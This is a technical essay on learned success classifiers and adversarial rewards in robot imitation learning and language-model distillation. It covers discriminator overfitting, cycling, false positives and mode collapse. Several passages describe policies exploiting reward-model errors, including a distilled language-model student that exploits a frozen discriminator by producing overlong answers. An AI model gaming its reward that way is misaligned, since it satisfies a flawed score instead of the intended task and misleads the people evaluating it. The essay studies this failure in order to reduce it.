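If the camera and lighting never change, the robot's joint angles and the mug's position and orientation determine all 21,168 numbers in an 84-by-84 colour image. For an arm with seven joints, that is seven numbers for the arm and six for the mug, so the robot's possible images form a 13-dimensional surface in a space of 21,168 dimensions. If someone moves the lamp slightly before taking the success photographs, the photographs lie on a different surface. A classifier can then separate them perfectly from the robot's images, even when both show the same scene.

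*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proved a general version of this for GANs. If real and generated images lie on low-dimensional surfaces that don't line up exactly, some discriminator gives 1 to almost all real images and 0 to almost all generated ones, and its score is flat around nearly every image. A tiny random shift is enough to ensure that the surfaces don't line up exactly. The JS divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close together the surfaces are.

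They also tested this by training an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, then freezing the generator and training a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator's images looked very good. A GAN's generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's score, and in one case this slope shrank about 100,000-fold over 4,000 discriminator steps.

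A robot's policy learns from differences in reward between the states it visits, and those differences also disappear when every state scores 0. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a simulated humanoid learning to walk from recorded motion. They paused the policy at three points in training and retrained the discriminator each time. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 steps, and its scores for the policy's motions dropped to zero.

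The test shows what can happen if the discriminator trains for too long between policy updates. In normal training, the discriminator and the policy both keep changing, and the reward often remains useful. Diwan and colleagues' method avoids the problem by using a fixed reward, but the adversarial method matched the recorded poses more closely on four of six motions. They write that it is still unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do. The danger is probably greatest early in training, when the policy's behaviour is furthest from the examples, as *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) points out.

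### When log D still gives a slope

Very different log-odds can all give scores near zero. Suppose every success photograph shows the arm raised out of the way, and the classifier gives these values for four of the robot's states:

| State | Log-odds | D | log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug 30 cm from the coaster | −12 | 0.000006 | −12 |
| Mug 20 cm from the coaster | −10 | 0.00005 | −10 |
| Mug 10 cm from the coaster | −8 | 0.0003 | −8 |
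| Mug 30 cm from the coaster, arm raised | −7 | 0.0009 | −7 |

If the reward is D, pushing the mug from 30 to 10 cm away adds only 0.0003 per step, which ordinary errors in the critic's predictions would hide. With log D, the same push adds 4 per step, so the policy can still learn to move the mug closer.

The last row shows how log D can reward the wrong behavior. Raising the arm without touching the mug adds 5 per step, more than pushing the mug most of the way to the coaster. All four scores are close to the ideal score for a negative, so training does little to put them in the right order.

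Retraining also corrects this kind of error very slowly. The derivative of −log(1 − D) with respect to the log-odds is D, so each visit to a state pushes its log-odds down in proportion to its score. The push is about 1,000 times as strong at a look-alike that scores 0.95 as at the raised arm, which scores 0.0009. The slope of log D among low-scoring states therefore depends mostly on which features the network happens to use.

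GANs have a similar trade-off. Their generators often minimise −log D to avoid the flat signal, but Arjovsky and Bottou found that the signal then grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse. They also proved that if the errors in the discriminator's score and slope are independent random noise, the updates have infinite variance and no preferred direction. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is too strong.

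### A boundary that can fall anywhere

Suppose a robot has to travel along a 10-metre corridor and has explored only the first 2 metres. All the success examples come from the far end, so a classifier can place its boundary anywhere between 2 and 10 metres and still separate the training data perfectly.

The training data don't determine whether the classifier's boundary falls 3 metres or 9 metres along the corridor. If it is at 9 metres, everything the robot can easily reach scores near zero. If it is at 3 metres, the robot can find high-scoring states just beyond the part it has explored. These false positives help because the robot moves there, the loop labels the new states as negatives, and the boundary moves further along the corridor.

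Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-dimensional maze where the start is in one corner and the success examples are in the opposite one. When they trained an ordinary classifier to convergence, it gave almost no reward except at the goal. Stopping early and penalising large weights made the score smoother, but following it could then lead the agent into a dead end. A smooth score tends to rise as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, even if a wall is in the way.

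Their method, MURAL, makes the classifier express uncertainty about states it has rarely seen. To score a state s, it fits the classifier twice, once with s added to the data as a success and once with s added as a failure. If p₁ is the probability of success according to the first fit and p₀ is the probability of failure according to the second, the score is

p₁/(p₁ + p₀)

For an unfamiliar state, each fit can easily match the label it is given, so both probabilities are near 1 and the score is near 0.5. If a state already appears many times as a negative, adding one success label changes the fit little, so p₁ is small.

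If the classifier fits each state separately, a state that appears g times among the success examples and n times among the negatives scores (g + 1)/(n + g + 2). A state that isn't among the success examples scores 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98, which encourages the policy to try new states. A network that generalises can also give higher scores to new states that resemble the success examples, which steers exploration towards those states.

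Li and colleagues compared MURAL with VICE on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, a four-legged robot in a maze, a robotic hand repositioning an object, and an arm that pushed a puck, lifted a ball or opened a door. Each method had 150 success examples and five training runs per task. MURAL outperformed VICE on all seven, according to the paper's success-rate curves. Policies trained with VICE often moved closer to the goal and then got stuck. VICE was a reasonably strong baseline, because the researchers tuned it for each task and tried it with mixup and with a penalty on large weights.

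Another test used a maze divided into a 16-by-16 grid, with the coordinates shuffled so that similar coordinates no longer meant nearby places. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, while VICE did not. Generalisation couldn't help here, so MURAL's advantage must have come from its reward for visiting new states.

Fitting the classifier twice would take 15 to 21 seconds per state. MURAL instead trains the network in advance so that a single update approximates each fit, which takes about 0.009 seconds. Training still took roughly 1.4 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier. The classifiers in these tasks received coordinates instead of camera images, so the results don't show whether MURAL helps when lighting or background reveals an image's source.

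### Features that mark the source of an image

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms, camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. GAIL worked well if the program ended episodes early to keep real successes out of the negatives. When the researchers added an irrelevant blue block and green block, GAIL failed.

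The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration without using the arm's movements. Its scores fell below 0.5 on 25 demonstrations it hadn't trained on, although these demonstrations showed the same task done by people. When the researchers started the robot's training episodes with the blocks in positions from the demonstrations, the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the two apart, and the robot did much better.

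This problem can get worse as the policy improves. At first, the discriminator can separate the two sets by whether the arm is doing anything useful. Once the robot often succeeds, that difference fades, and the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant features.

To keep the discriminator from using irrelevant features, TRAIL tests it on images that contain no information about the task. These are the first ten frames of each demonstration and each robot episode, before the arm has done much. If the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly, it must be using an irrelevant feature, so TRAIL reverses the training loss on these frames until the discriminator stops using that feature.

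The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a maximum of 200. "Altered images" means random changes to brightness, contrast, cropping and so on.

| Task | Altered images | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the red block | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift the red block | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | Yes | 30 | 180 |
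| Lift it with two extra blocks present | No | 5 | 10 |

Neither remedy was enough alone when the extra blocks were present. Random image changes don't hide a block's position relative to the others, and the discriminator can't discard position because it needs the red block's location. TRAIL also worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a difference that made GAIL with early stopping perform worse.

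VICE can't use this remedy directly, because photographs of a finished task have no early frames. An engineer would also have to photograph the untouched scene, under the same conditions as the success photographs.

Żołna and colleagues also tested the case where the discriminator separates the sets perfectly, giving every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every robot frame a reward of 0. The robot still earned about half of TRAIL's reward on the simple lifting task, but it learned nothing with the extra blocks. The partial success was probably because the replay buffer also contained the demonstrations, so the critic could learn that states like those in the demonstrations were valuable, much as in SQIL.

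The retraining loop can't correct a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant feature that the policy can't control. Suppose a lamp is on in every success photograph and off whenever the robot practises. Every negative example then shows the lamp off, so the rule "lamp on means success" fits all the training data. The classifier can score every frame from the robot near zero, including those with the mug on the coaster.

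### Why a small set of examples makes this worse

With few success examples, a classifier can memorise each one. Singh and colleagues' book-shelving robot had 80 success photographs. At ten classifier steps per 1,000 time steps, with success photographs making up half of each batch, its classifier would train on each photograph about 300 times. With 50,000 photographs, training would end before the classifier had used them all once, so memorising them would be much harder.

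Chance patterns are also more common in small sets. Suppose an image has 10,000 independent irrelevant details, each present half the time. Among 10 photographs, about 20 of these details will be present in all or absent from all, but among 80, almost certainly none will be. These patterns could help explain why VICE seems to need hundreds or thousands of examples, although 80 were enough for the cloth-draping robot.

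Taking more photographs doesn't remove a feature that they all share because of how they were taken. If the same lamp is on in all 50,000, the classifier can still use it. A smaller set taken at different times of day, with the background rearranged, could work better than a large set from one session.

### Recent evidence and remedies

*Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) reports similar trouble in imitation learning with 100 demonstrations per task. IQ-MPC, an adversarial method that plans with a learned model of the environment, succeeded 12% to 79% of the time on six simulated manipulation tasks. The paper's method, CDRED, succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. It replaces the discriminator with estimates of how common a state is in the demonstrations and in the robot's own experience.

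They blame a discriminator that became too powerful even though IQ-MPC penalised steep changes in its output. The success rates alone don't prove this, because they compare whole methods, with three training runs each. In a running task with camera images, IQ-MPC had the same problem when the demonstrations came from an expert trained on coordinates, but it did well when the expert had been trained on images. Both experts had learned the same task, so the discriminator may have picked up on differences in how they moved.

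*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino et al., 2025) replaces each video frame with a map of brightness changes to remove irrelevant features from the input. A pixel becomes +1 if it brightened by more than a threshold since the previous frame, −1 if it darkened by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The program compares logarithms of brightness, so doubling the brightness of the whole video doesn't change the map: log 2I_t − log 2I_{t−1} = log I_t − log I_{t−1}. It also shifts one of the two frames by a pixel so that stationary objects leave an outline.

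On simulated movement tasks where the demonstration videos looked different from the robot's view, this method scored 858 with a changed background, against 441 for the best earlier method. In the "Full" setting, it scored 898 against 203. But the earlier method did better at opening a door under changed lighting, with 150 against 111. The brightness map also discards colour, so it wouldn't suit a robot that must choose a red mug over a blue one.

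Adding noise to the classifier's inputs, altering the training images, penalising steep gradients and estimating uncertainty can all reduce both failures, because they make it harder for the classifier to separate the two classes completely. Noise and gradient penalties also make a finished task harder to tell from a near miss, and altering the images hides features such as colour even when the task depends on them. Estimating uncertainty requires extra computation and sends the robot to states just because they are new.

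Even a discriminator that can barely separate the two sets may give a poor reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL to play a table game in which a peg strikes a ball, and froze the discriminator whenever it became too accurate. Its accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, close to the 50% expected at equilibrium, but the robot played badly. The discriminator had learned that experts keep the peg near the ball, but doing that is not enough to play well. It may also have recognised experts by the size of their movements.

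## Cycling, forgetting and the choice of which past states to keep

Training in *KlaskTron-IL* was at least stable, but in other cases the policy and the classifier never settle. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists three ways GAN training can be unstable: it diverges, it cycles around the equilibrium, or the generator collapses onto a few kinds of output. A retraining loop can fail in all three ways, and the choice of negatives affects how likely they are.

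### Circling the equilibrium

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) uses a tiny GAN, the Dirac-GAN, to show why alternating updates need not converge. All the real data sit at 0 on a line. The generator's only parameter is the position of the single point it produces, and the discriminator's only parameter is its slope.

The example also applies to a robot. Suppose the policy always leaves the mug θ centimetres to the right of the coaster's centre (to the left if θ is negative), and every success photograph shows it at the centre. The classifier's log-odds of success are w · x, where x is the mug's position relative to the centre, so the centre gets a success probability of 0.5 whatever w is. If the mug lands on the right, training lowers w. Once w is negative, positions further left score higher, and the policy learns to leave the mug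 further left to increase its reward.

With the reward −log(1 − D) and very small updates, the two parameters change at the rates

dθ/dt = w · D(θ)

dw/dt = −θ · D(θ)

where D(θ) is the score at the mug's current position. Multiplying the first rate by θ and the second by w and adding them gives zero, so θ² + w² never changes. The pair (θ, w) moves in a circle around the equilibrium at θ = 0, w = 0 and never gets closer to it. The table follows one lap from θ = 1.

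| Mug's position θ | Slope w | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (right of centre) | 0 | The classifier learns to score the right side lower |
| 0 (on target) | −1 | The policy keeps moving left, where scores are higher |
| −1 (left of centre) | 0 | The classifier learns to score the left side lower |
| 0 (on target) | 1 | The policy keeps moving right, where scores are higher |

The mug reaches its target position, 0, twice per cycle, but the classifier's slope, w, is steepest at those moments, so the policy overshoots. The classifier's loss doesn't depend on w while the mug is at 0, so training doesn't flatten the slope in time.

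Real updates have a finite size, which can push the parameters away from the equilibrium. If both parameters change at the same time with learning rate h, each step multiplies θ² + w² by 1 + h²D². With h = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps when the parameters are close to it. A retraining loop updates the classifier and the policy in turn, and Mescheder and colleagues found that alternating updates produced stable cycles. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) proves that the circling also occurs with a loss that compares each generated item directly with a real one, a type of loss now common in work on language models.

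A robot's training is unlikely to trace regular circles, because its policy learns from noisy trial and error and its classifier has many thousands of parameters. The example also depends on the data being concentrated on a point or a thin surface, which is probably true of images from a fixed camera. For data that fill the whole space, other researchers have proved that GAN training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Still, the Dirac-GAN shows that a policy can reach the right behaviour and then leave it because the reward is higher elsewhere, even when both networks are as simple as possible.

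### Penalties that damp the cycles

Mescheder and colleagues stop the circling by adding (γ/2) · w² to the discriminator's loss. This gradient penalty pulls the slope towards zero even when the mug is on target. With γ = 0.2, each lap near the equilibrium ends at about 28% of its starting distance. Adding random noise to the data also makes the example converge. The example does not converge with WGAN-GP, a popular variant of the penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0.

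The result extends to general GANs, but the proof assumes that training starts near an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the real data exactly. A robot trained on photographs of a finished task has no such equilibrium, because it must also pass through unfinished states. The proof therefore doesn't cover VICE, although a gradient penalty may still help. Kostrikov and colleagues added one to discriminator-actor-critic because a discriminator trained on replayed data overfits easily.

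*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) identified another source of drift in imitation learning by proving that a perfect copy of the expert is not an equilibrium of GAIL. Suppose the policy already matches an expert who pushes the mug 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time, and the discriminator gives 0.5 to everything. Every action then earns the same reward, so only the bonus for varied actions still influences the policy, and it pulls the policy towards pushing and waiting equally often. Setting the bonus to zero would remove the drift, but the policy needs the bonus to explore.

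VICE's original formula should avoid this drift because, at equilibrium, its f equals log π(a|s), which offsets the bonus. In Singh and colleagues' off-policy version, f depends only on the image, so it can't offset a bonus that depends on the action.

C-GAIL adds a penalty of (k/2) · (D − 0.5)² to the discriminator's loss, which pulls scores towards 0.5. With four demonstrations and five runs per task, the penalty made swings in performance more than three times smaller on a simulated walker and about ten times smaller on a four-legged robot. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, plain GAIL scored 2,087 with a spread of 187, and the penalised version scored 2,411 with a spread of 21. The expert scored 2,408. Luo, Pearce and colleagues proved stability only for a simplified one-step problem and for a version that needs the expert's action probabilities, so the practical algorithm has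 no guarantee of stability.

The penalty could also weaken a success classifier. For a look-alike that appears only among the negatives, the optimal score stays at 0 when k = 1 but rises to 0.35 when k = 10. The C-GAIL experiments included both values. The real success would still score higher, at about 0.5, but by a smaller margin than without the penalty.

Other recent work changes how the discriminator's score becomes a reward. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes overconfident discriminators that give poor behaviour a score near 1, which causes huge jumps in reward unless the program limits them. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a learning procedure to search for a reward formula that keeps training stable.

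### How an old look-alike returns

The policy can also cycle between separate false positives. Suppose the mug task has two look-alikes. In F1, the one from the earlier example, the mug is in front of the coaster. In F2, the gripper holds the mug in the air so that it covers the coaster in the picture. The policy finds F1, the classifier learns to score it low, and the policy moves to F2. If the negatives are only the current policy's states, the classifier now trains on F2 and no longer on F1.

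The classifier's low score for F1 may depend on a single weight. In the earlier mug classifier, the real success had log-odds of 2.95, or a score of 0.95. Suppose F1 has the same log-odds except for a weight of −6 on a feature that only F1 shows, which lowers its score to 0.05. Engineers often add a penalty that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Once F1 is gone from the data, no training examples counteract the shrinking of its weight. If the weight shrinks by 1% per step, F1's score rises to 0.68 after 100 steps and 0.90 after 200. Even without the penalty, updates for F2 can accidentally raise F1's score.

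By then the classifier scores F2 low, so the policy gets more reward by going back to F1. Each return is probably quicker than the first discovery, because the policy network may still produce most of the required movements.

Ma and colleagues describe the same problem in a language model that can give a correct answer, a made-up answer or an unhelpful refusal. If an update shifts the model from made-up answers to refusals, the discriminator gets little further training on made-up answers, although the model can still produce them.

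Keeping old states among the negatives counters this. In off-policy VICE and discriminator-actor-critic, the replay buffer keeps them as a side effect. Both F1 and F2 stay in the data, so a classifier with suitable features can score both low at once.

### Why the average of past policies is a better opponent

Game theory gives a reason to keep old states even if the classifier is too weak to suppress both look-alikes. Suppose it can suppress only one at a time, and the policy earns these rewards:

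| Classifier suppresses | F1 | F2 | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| F2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If each side responds to the other's latest choice, the policy always goes to the look-alike that the classifier has just stopped suppressing. It earns 0.9 every round and never does the task. Over 100 rounds it earns 90, but the same visits would have earned only 50 if the classifier had suppressed F1 the whole time. The difference of 40 is the classifier's regret, which is how much more it lost in total than it would have with the best single choice in hindsight. (Everitt and colleagues use "regret" for a different quantity.) A learning method is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero, which does not happen when the classifier always responds to the latest policy.

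In fictitious play, a procedure from the 1950s, each side instead chooses its best response to the average of the other's past choices. If the classifier has suppressed F1 and F2 equally often, each has an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for the real success. In games like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss and each has a finite number of options, the averages of the two sides' choices provably converge. Here the policy's average approaches always doing the task.

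*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to imitation learning. One side uses a no-regret method and the other computes its best response each round. The paper proves that this finds a policy close to equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds. It also proves that, when each step's reward lies between −1 and 1, a policy within ε of equilibrium earns at most 2εT less total reward than the expert over a run of T steps. For ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the gap is at most 2.

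When the discriminator is updated with a no-regret algorithm, the policy trained against it can still change abruptly from round to round. The average of the policies from all rounds would be close to equilibrium, but using it requires storing every past policy and picking one at random for each episode. Swamy and colleagues instead give the policy a bonus for varied actions, so that it changes smoothly enough for a single policy to be near equilibrium. VICE uses the same kind of bonus.

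The practical algorithm AdRIL keeps every past run of the policy as negative examples. In a simplified case, it gives a reward of 1 at each state and action in the demonstrations, a small penalty at those from earlier runs that don't match the demonstrations, and 0 elsewhere. It outperformed GAIL on all the simulated movement tasks tested, over five runs each.

The guarantee applies to an idealised setting with a finite number of states, full demonstrations and a learner that can find the best policy for any reward. Off-policy VICE is similar in that it trains its classifier on a mixture of states from all past policies. But it updates the classifier and policy for only a few steps each per round, and its success photographs don't come from an expert's complete runs. The theory therefore supports keeping old negatives but doesn't prove that VICE converges.

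### What old negatives cost

A classifier trained on the whole buffer is trained partly against old policies, although the engineer wants to correct only the current one. Suppose a robot can put a book in a left or a right slot, and the success photographs show each slot equally often. The robot used only the left slot in the first half of training and has used only the right one since. The buffer then also shows each slot equally often, so training gives the classifier no basis for scoring one slot higher, even though the current policy never uses the left slot.

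The delay can also be useful. In the earlier example with a single success state, a policy that spends 90% of its time there gets a score of 0.53 with current negatives. If that state makes up only 50% of the buffer, the score with replayed negatives is 0.67, so a robot that has learned the task keeps more of its reward. This advantage shrinks if training continues long enough for successes to fill the buffer.

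One compromise gives old data less weight. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* treats the learner as a weighted group of past policies. Each new policy gets a weight α, and all the older weights are multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the newest policy gets 10% of the weight and one from ten rounds earlier gets 3.5%. The discriminator trains on the buffer with these weights, and the program picks a policy with the same probabilities at the start of each episode. The negatives therefore match the group's behaviour, whereas negatives from unweighted replay don't match the latest policy's behaviour. The method outperformed discriminator-actor-critic on simulated control tasks, with both coordinates and camera images as input.

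### Evidence from language models

The most direct test of old negatives comes from distillation, in which a small language model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). When a company sells access to a teacher but reveals only its answers, the usual method is to train the student to reproduce those answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced an adversarial alternative called generative adversarial distillation (GAD). Its discriminator reads a question with an answer and returns a number r. For each question, training minimises

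−log σ(r(teacher's answer) − r(student's answer))

so the discriminator learns to give the teacher's answer a higher number. The student then trains by reinforcement learning with r as its reward. Only the current student's answers serve as negatives.

With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after ordinary copying and 50.8 after GAD. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a score of 50 means they were as good as GPT-4o's own.

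Ye and colleagues also froze a discriminator and trained a student on its score. After about 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or word pieces), while the teacher's averaged 329. The researchers saw no such failure over thousands of steps when they retrained the discriminator. But retraining may not have completely stopped the drift toward longer answers. The 7-billion-parameter student's average answer still grew from 345 to 414 tokens, further from the teacher's average, and the researchers took length into account when choosing which version of each student to report.

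GAD also depends on a balance between the student and the discriminator. When the discriminator had no initial training, the same student scored only 49.0, slightly less than with copying. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Ma and colleagues, most of them at Meta, changed GAD's negatives in September 2026. They kept a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each with a question, the teacher's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the student. They drew half of each discriminator batch from this pool and half from the current student, without changing the batch size. The student itself trained only on fresh answers, whereas the policy in off-policy VICE also learns from old experience.

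The change raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD. The experiments covered two students, four sets of questions and three judge models, and the new method scored higher in all 24 combinations. These results are not independent, because the judges scored the same answers, but with three paired training runs per student, luck alone is unlikely to explain them.

They also measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the current student. Over 748 updates, its accuracy fell below chance six times with GAD and once with the pool. Its lowest accuracy was 41% with GAD and 46% with the pool. These figures are only suggestive, because each method was run once and each discriminator was tested against a different student.

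The pool is also too small to test forgetting over long periods. It holds about 16 steps of comparisons, so if a student returned to an error after 100 steps, the pool would no longer contain any examples of it. The gains may come mostly from smoothing out random changes between batches. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' theory, which predicts a more accurate reward if the pool reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, a condition they assume but do not prove.

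The positives are GPT-5 Chat's answers, which nobody checked for correctness, so the discriminator learns what is typical of GPT-5 Chat, including its mistakes. The study therefore supports keeping some old negatives in adversarial training, but it doesn't show that doing so would reduce a success classifier's false positives.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SODA* that distillation doesn't need a discriminator. They record the student's answers once, before training, then train the student directly to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, trained ten times faster and used 27% less peak memory.

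A single snapshot works for language models partly because an untrained student already produces full answers that contain its typical errors. An untrained robot mostly moves at random, so a snapshot of its states would miss F1 and F2. The fixed classifier in the 2018 simulations had such negatives and did badly. SODA also has no separate reward model whose errors the student's training could exploit, whereas a robot learning from success photographs needs some kind of reward to practise.

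Adversarial distillation has since spread beyond chat. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to reason and keeps buffers of both positive and negative examples. It also updates the discriminator several times per policy update and limits the size of the reward. *TAD* (2026) applies the approach to robot policies, using a fixed collection of a teacher's runs as the positives. It gives the discriminator no separate initial training, and its student is first trained on different demonstrations, so the student's runs may be easy to distinguish from the teacher's at first.

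### Settling on one kind of success

Mode collapse occurs when a GAN's generator produces only a few kinds of output, such as the same face repeatedly. Mescheder and colleagues found that GANs trained on large image collections collapsed quickly without a penalty, while their gradient penalty kept training stable. The equivalent in a retraining loop is a policy that settles on one kind of success, such as always using the right-hand slot.

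The reward formula affects how strongly training resists this. With log D − log(1 − D) and an optimal classifier, the policy's average reward is the sum of d_π(s) · log(p₊(s)/d_π(s)), the negative KL divergence from d_π to p₊. If we ignore the states on the way to the shelf, a policy that splits its time evenly between the two slots gets 0, and one that uses a single slot gets log 0.5, or −0.69. A policy that sometimes drops the book on the floor gets an unlimited penalty, because no success example shows the book there. Training therefore discourages outcomes outside the examples far more than it discourages missing some of them, and a policy that can't reach one slot does best by concentrating on the other.

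Ye and colleagues saw this in a toy problem where the teacher's outputs, digits from 0 to 9, formed several clusters, but the student could produce only one bell-shaped cluster. Ordinary copying spread the student's outputs across all the clusters and the gaps between them. GAD concentrated the outputs on clusters the student could reach. Ye and colleagues consider this an advantage for a small model that can't imitate everything its teacher does.

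The choice of negatives determines whether a collapsed policy stays where it is. Suppose the policy always uses the right slot. If all negatives come from the current policy, the optimal classifier scores the right slot 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 and the unused left slot 1. The policy is then likely to switch to the left slot, which reverses the scores, and it may keep alternating. If the negatives instead come from a buffer that contains both slots equally often, both score 0.5 and the policy gains nothing by switching.

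For a robot that only has to shelve a book, using the same slot every time is acceptable, and constantly switching slots wastes training. Collapse onto one slot is a problem when that slot may be full or out of reach. Singh and colleagues started the arm from random positions, and their trained policy usually chose the nearest slot, so it kept more than one way to succeed. Varying the starting conditions is probably the simplest protection against collapse, since no single movement then works every time.

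If the starting conditions can't vary, an engineer can reward variety directly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes a method that gives the policy a random code as an extra input at the start of each run. A second network predicts the code from the resulting behaviour, and the policy gets more reward when the prediction is accurate, so different codes come to produce different behaviour. With a success classifier, this could have an unwanted effect, because one code may lead to the left slot, another to the right slot and a third to a look-alike.

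## Does retraining remove false positives or only shift the policy to new ones?

Singh describes VICE as a process that continues until nobody can tell the policy's states from the success examples. Even then, the classifier may have false positives in places the policy doesn't go. The claim that retraining fixes exploitation can therefore mean three things:

- The current policy doesn't exploit the current classifier.
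- No policy from the training run would exploit the final classifier.
- No policy that the robot could possibly run would exploit the final classifier.

The results for VICE are almost entirely about the current policy. Fu and colleagues trained a policy alongside its classifier and measured how close to the goal the policy finished. Singh reports that the classifier's success probabilities correlate strongly with actual success, apparently on the trained policy's own runs.

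An engineer could check the earlier policies by scoring their stored states with the final classifier and having a person look at the highest-scoring ones. Even if the person found no false positives, the classifier could still produce them in states that no policy in the run had reached.

### The argument for removal

Retraining would remove every false positive that the robot could exploit if all five of the statements in bold below were true.

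Training pushes the policy towards high scores, so it probably finds the classifier's false positives better than an engineer who picks negatives by hand. False positives that the policy never finds do it no harm, but another policy might find them. Diwan and colleagues point out that a discriminator's output is arbitrary in places that neither the policy nor the demonstrations cover.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent was supposed to stay in the inner room, and a reward model learned this from comparisons between pieces of the agent's behaviour. Because the agent rarely left the inner room, the model had little data on the outer room and sometimes gave it spuriously high rewards. The researchers then froze the reward model and computed a new policy for it. Some new policies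 did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned nearly no true reward. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures, because averaging shrinks errors that the models don't share.

**Retraining lowers the scores of the false positives it finds.** Each visit to one adds a negative example, and training pushes the score down hardest where it is high. But the classifier must keep up with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the discriminator under-trained and open to exploitation. If the policy needs one round to find a new false positive and the classifier needs three to correct it, the policy always has one that still scores high.

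**The correction spreads to similar failures but not to real successes.** This worked in the mug example, where one feature separated the look-alike from the real success. It is harder with near misses, such as a mug that counts as a failure because it overhangs the coaster by 5 mm. If the correction affects every position within 1 cm of that one, it also lowers the score of mugs that are fully on the coaster but close to its edge. If it affects only positions within 1 mm, the policy can move the mug by 2 mm and get the high score again.

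Retraining can plausibly remove a false positive for good if old states stay among the negatives and the network can fit them all. Otherwise, the classifier can start labeling those states as successes again once the policy stops visiting them.

Retraining may remove all the false positives before training ends. A robot arm's limited reach restricts the states it can visit, and many false positives share a cause, such as a blocked camera, so one correction may fix a whole group. But the number of distinct states grows very quickly with the number of things that can vary, so some false positives may remain.

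### Counting the corrections

A simple count illustrates that growth, although it doesn't model any real network. Suppose each state is described by d numbers between 0 and 1, and each retraining corrects every state within 0.1 of a visited false positive along every dimension. Each correction then covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so covering the whole space takes at least (1/0.2)^d = 5^d corrections.

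| Dimensions (d) | Corrections needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 13 | 1,220,703,125 |

Fu and colleagues' simulations ran for at most 1,000 rounds. If each dimension of the state space is divided into five and each round corrects one of the resulting cubes, that is enough to cover four dimensions (625 cubes) but not five (3,125). A seven-jointed arm and a loose mug together have 13 dimensions, or about 1.2 billion cubes. Even if each of 10 million time steps corrected a different cube, the robot would cover only 0.8% of the space.

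The real number of corrections could be far smaller, because only false positives need correcting. If one cube in 1,000 contained a false positive, about 1.2 million corrections would be enough. One correction to a neural network can also affect many cubes. If each one fixed 10,000 cubes that shared a feature, such as a mug held in the air, about 122 would be enough. Whether retraining eventually removes all the false positives therefore depends mostly on how widely the network generalises, which nobody seems to have measured for a retrained success classifier.

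### Steering the policy instead

Arguably, VICE can work even if its classifier is wrong about some states, as long as the policy reaches a real success that scores higher than anything else it can easily find.

Suppose that each time retraining drives the policy away from a false positive, the policy moves to a real success with probability 0.1 and to a new false positive otherwise. It then needs 10 moves on average to reach a real success, and 99.5% of training runs reach one within 50 moves. These figures don't depend on the total number of false positives. If the probability were 0.001, the average would be 1,000 moves, so the reply is strongest when real successes are easy to reach compared with false positives.

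This probably explains the cloth-draping robot's success better than the removal of every false positive does. The robot took only 25,000 time steps, far too few to visit every kind of failure, yet it draped the cloth in all ten trials.

Steering supports only the claim about the current policy, and mislabelled successes can still lead that policy away from the task later. An engineer can avoid this by stopping training at the right moment and keeping the policy, but choosing that moment requires a way to recognise success other than the classifier.

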